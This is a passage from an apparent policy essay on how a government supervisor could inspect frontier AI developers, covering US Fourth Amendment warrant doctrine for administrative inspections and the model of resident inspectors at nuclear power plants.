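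*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes starting with a contract between AI developers. It notes that before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members, published its findings, and suspended or expelled banks that failed its examinations. Legislation later replaced this arrangement. Expulsion was a serious threat because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with one another. AI developers do not depend on each other in this way, so their contract would have to create a comparable penalty, and it would not bind a company that refused to sign.

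### Whether officials could enter without consent

If Congress created a supervisor with a right to inspect, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches, would apply to its visits. The leading case is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), which began in 1975 when the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho refused to let a federal workplace-safety inspector into the non-public part of the business. The law allowed such inspections without a warrant, but the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed one if the business did not consent.

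This kind of warrant is fairly easy to get because the agency does not have to show that the business has probably broken the law. It can either give a judge specific evidence of a violation or show that it chose the business under a reasonable general plan based on neutral criteria. A plan to inspect every frontier developer once a year, with extra visits chosen at random, should qualify. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so inspectors can still arrive unannounced. The warrant has to specify the place and scope of the search, which could cause trouble if officials went to a developer's office and found that the logs were in another company's data centre.

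A judge could not issue such a warrant today solely on an official's view that OpenAI should be inspected. Congress would first have to authorise the inspections. A police search for evidence of a crime is a separate matter and requires a stronger showing.

The Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that turned up stolen vehicles. Such an inspection is constitutional if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute provides an adequate substitute for a warrant, which means it gives owners notice to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

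In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court read the exception narrowly. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court ruled that owners must have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before they are punished. It held that hotels were not a closely regulated industry, even though they needed licences and had to follow many rules. It had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It also said that nothing inherent in running a hotel posed a clear and significant risk to the public.

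AI development would probably not qualify for warrantless inspections at present. Developers need no federal licence, and the state laws on frontier AI are new and mostly require documents. A statute like the one Wills proposes would change that by making supervision a condition of training. The government would also have a stronger argument that the industry is dangerous than Los Angeles had about hotels, especially after the Hugging Face attack. Being new would not necessarily disqualify the industry. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court observed that if only a long history of regulation counted, new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could never face warrantless inspections.

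The other conditions are harder to meet. A court might ask why inspectors could not get a warrant in advance, since that would preserve the surprise. The agency could answer that logs change quickly and that it needs to check them often, but that may not be enough. Wills's scheme also conflicts with the *Burger* test. Wills wants supervisors to decide what to examine and when, but warrantless inspections are lawful partly because the statute restricts those choices.

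Congress could avoid most of this dispute by requiring a warrant when a developer refuses entry. For documents, it could give the supervisor subpoena power and let companies quickly challenge a subpoena before an administrative judge. Under *Patel*, officials may guard a hotel's register while an objection is pending if they suspect that someone will tamper with it. The equivalent for an AI developer could be an order to preserve its logs until the judge decides. These procedures would delay supervisors by days or perhaps weeks, which seems reasonable in exchange for a check on their discretion.

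### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had inspectors permanently stationed at power plants since the late 1970s. Its inspection regulation, section 50.70 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has long required a plant's operator to let them examine its records, premises and activities. The operator must also give them rent-free office space. Resident inspectors get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and followed the rules on security and radiation safety.

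METR has similar access at Anthropic, but only by contract. A nuclear inspector has a legal right of access, and plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. An AI supervisor with the same right could examine a developer's monitoring system without warning, before anyone could reconnect a cluster of machines that the system had been missing.

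The nuclear inspectors' right to inspect rests on the operator's licence. Nobody may run a reactor without one, and the commission can suspend it. Nuclear plants also have well-established measures of danger, such as the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core, so an inspector who finds a faulty pump has a reasonable idea of how much it matters. AI has no comparable measure yet. A resident inspector at a frontier developer could quickly find that 1% of agents' actions went unreviewed, but would have much less guidance on whether that was dangerous enough to stop the work.
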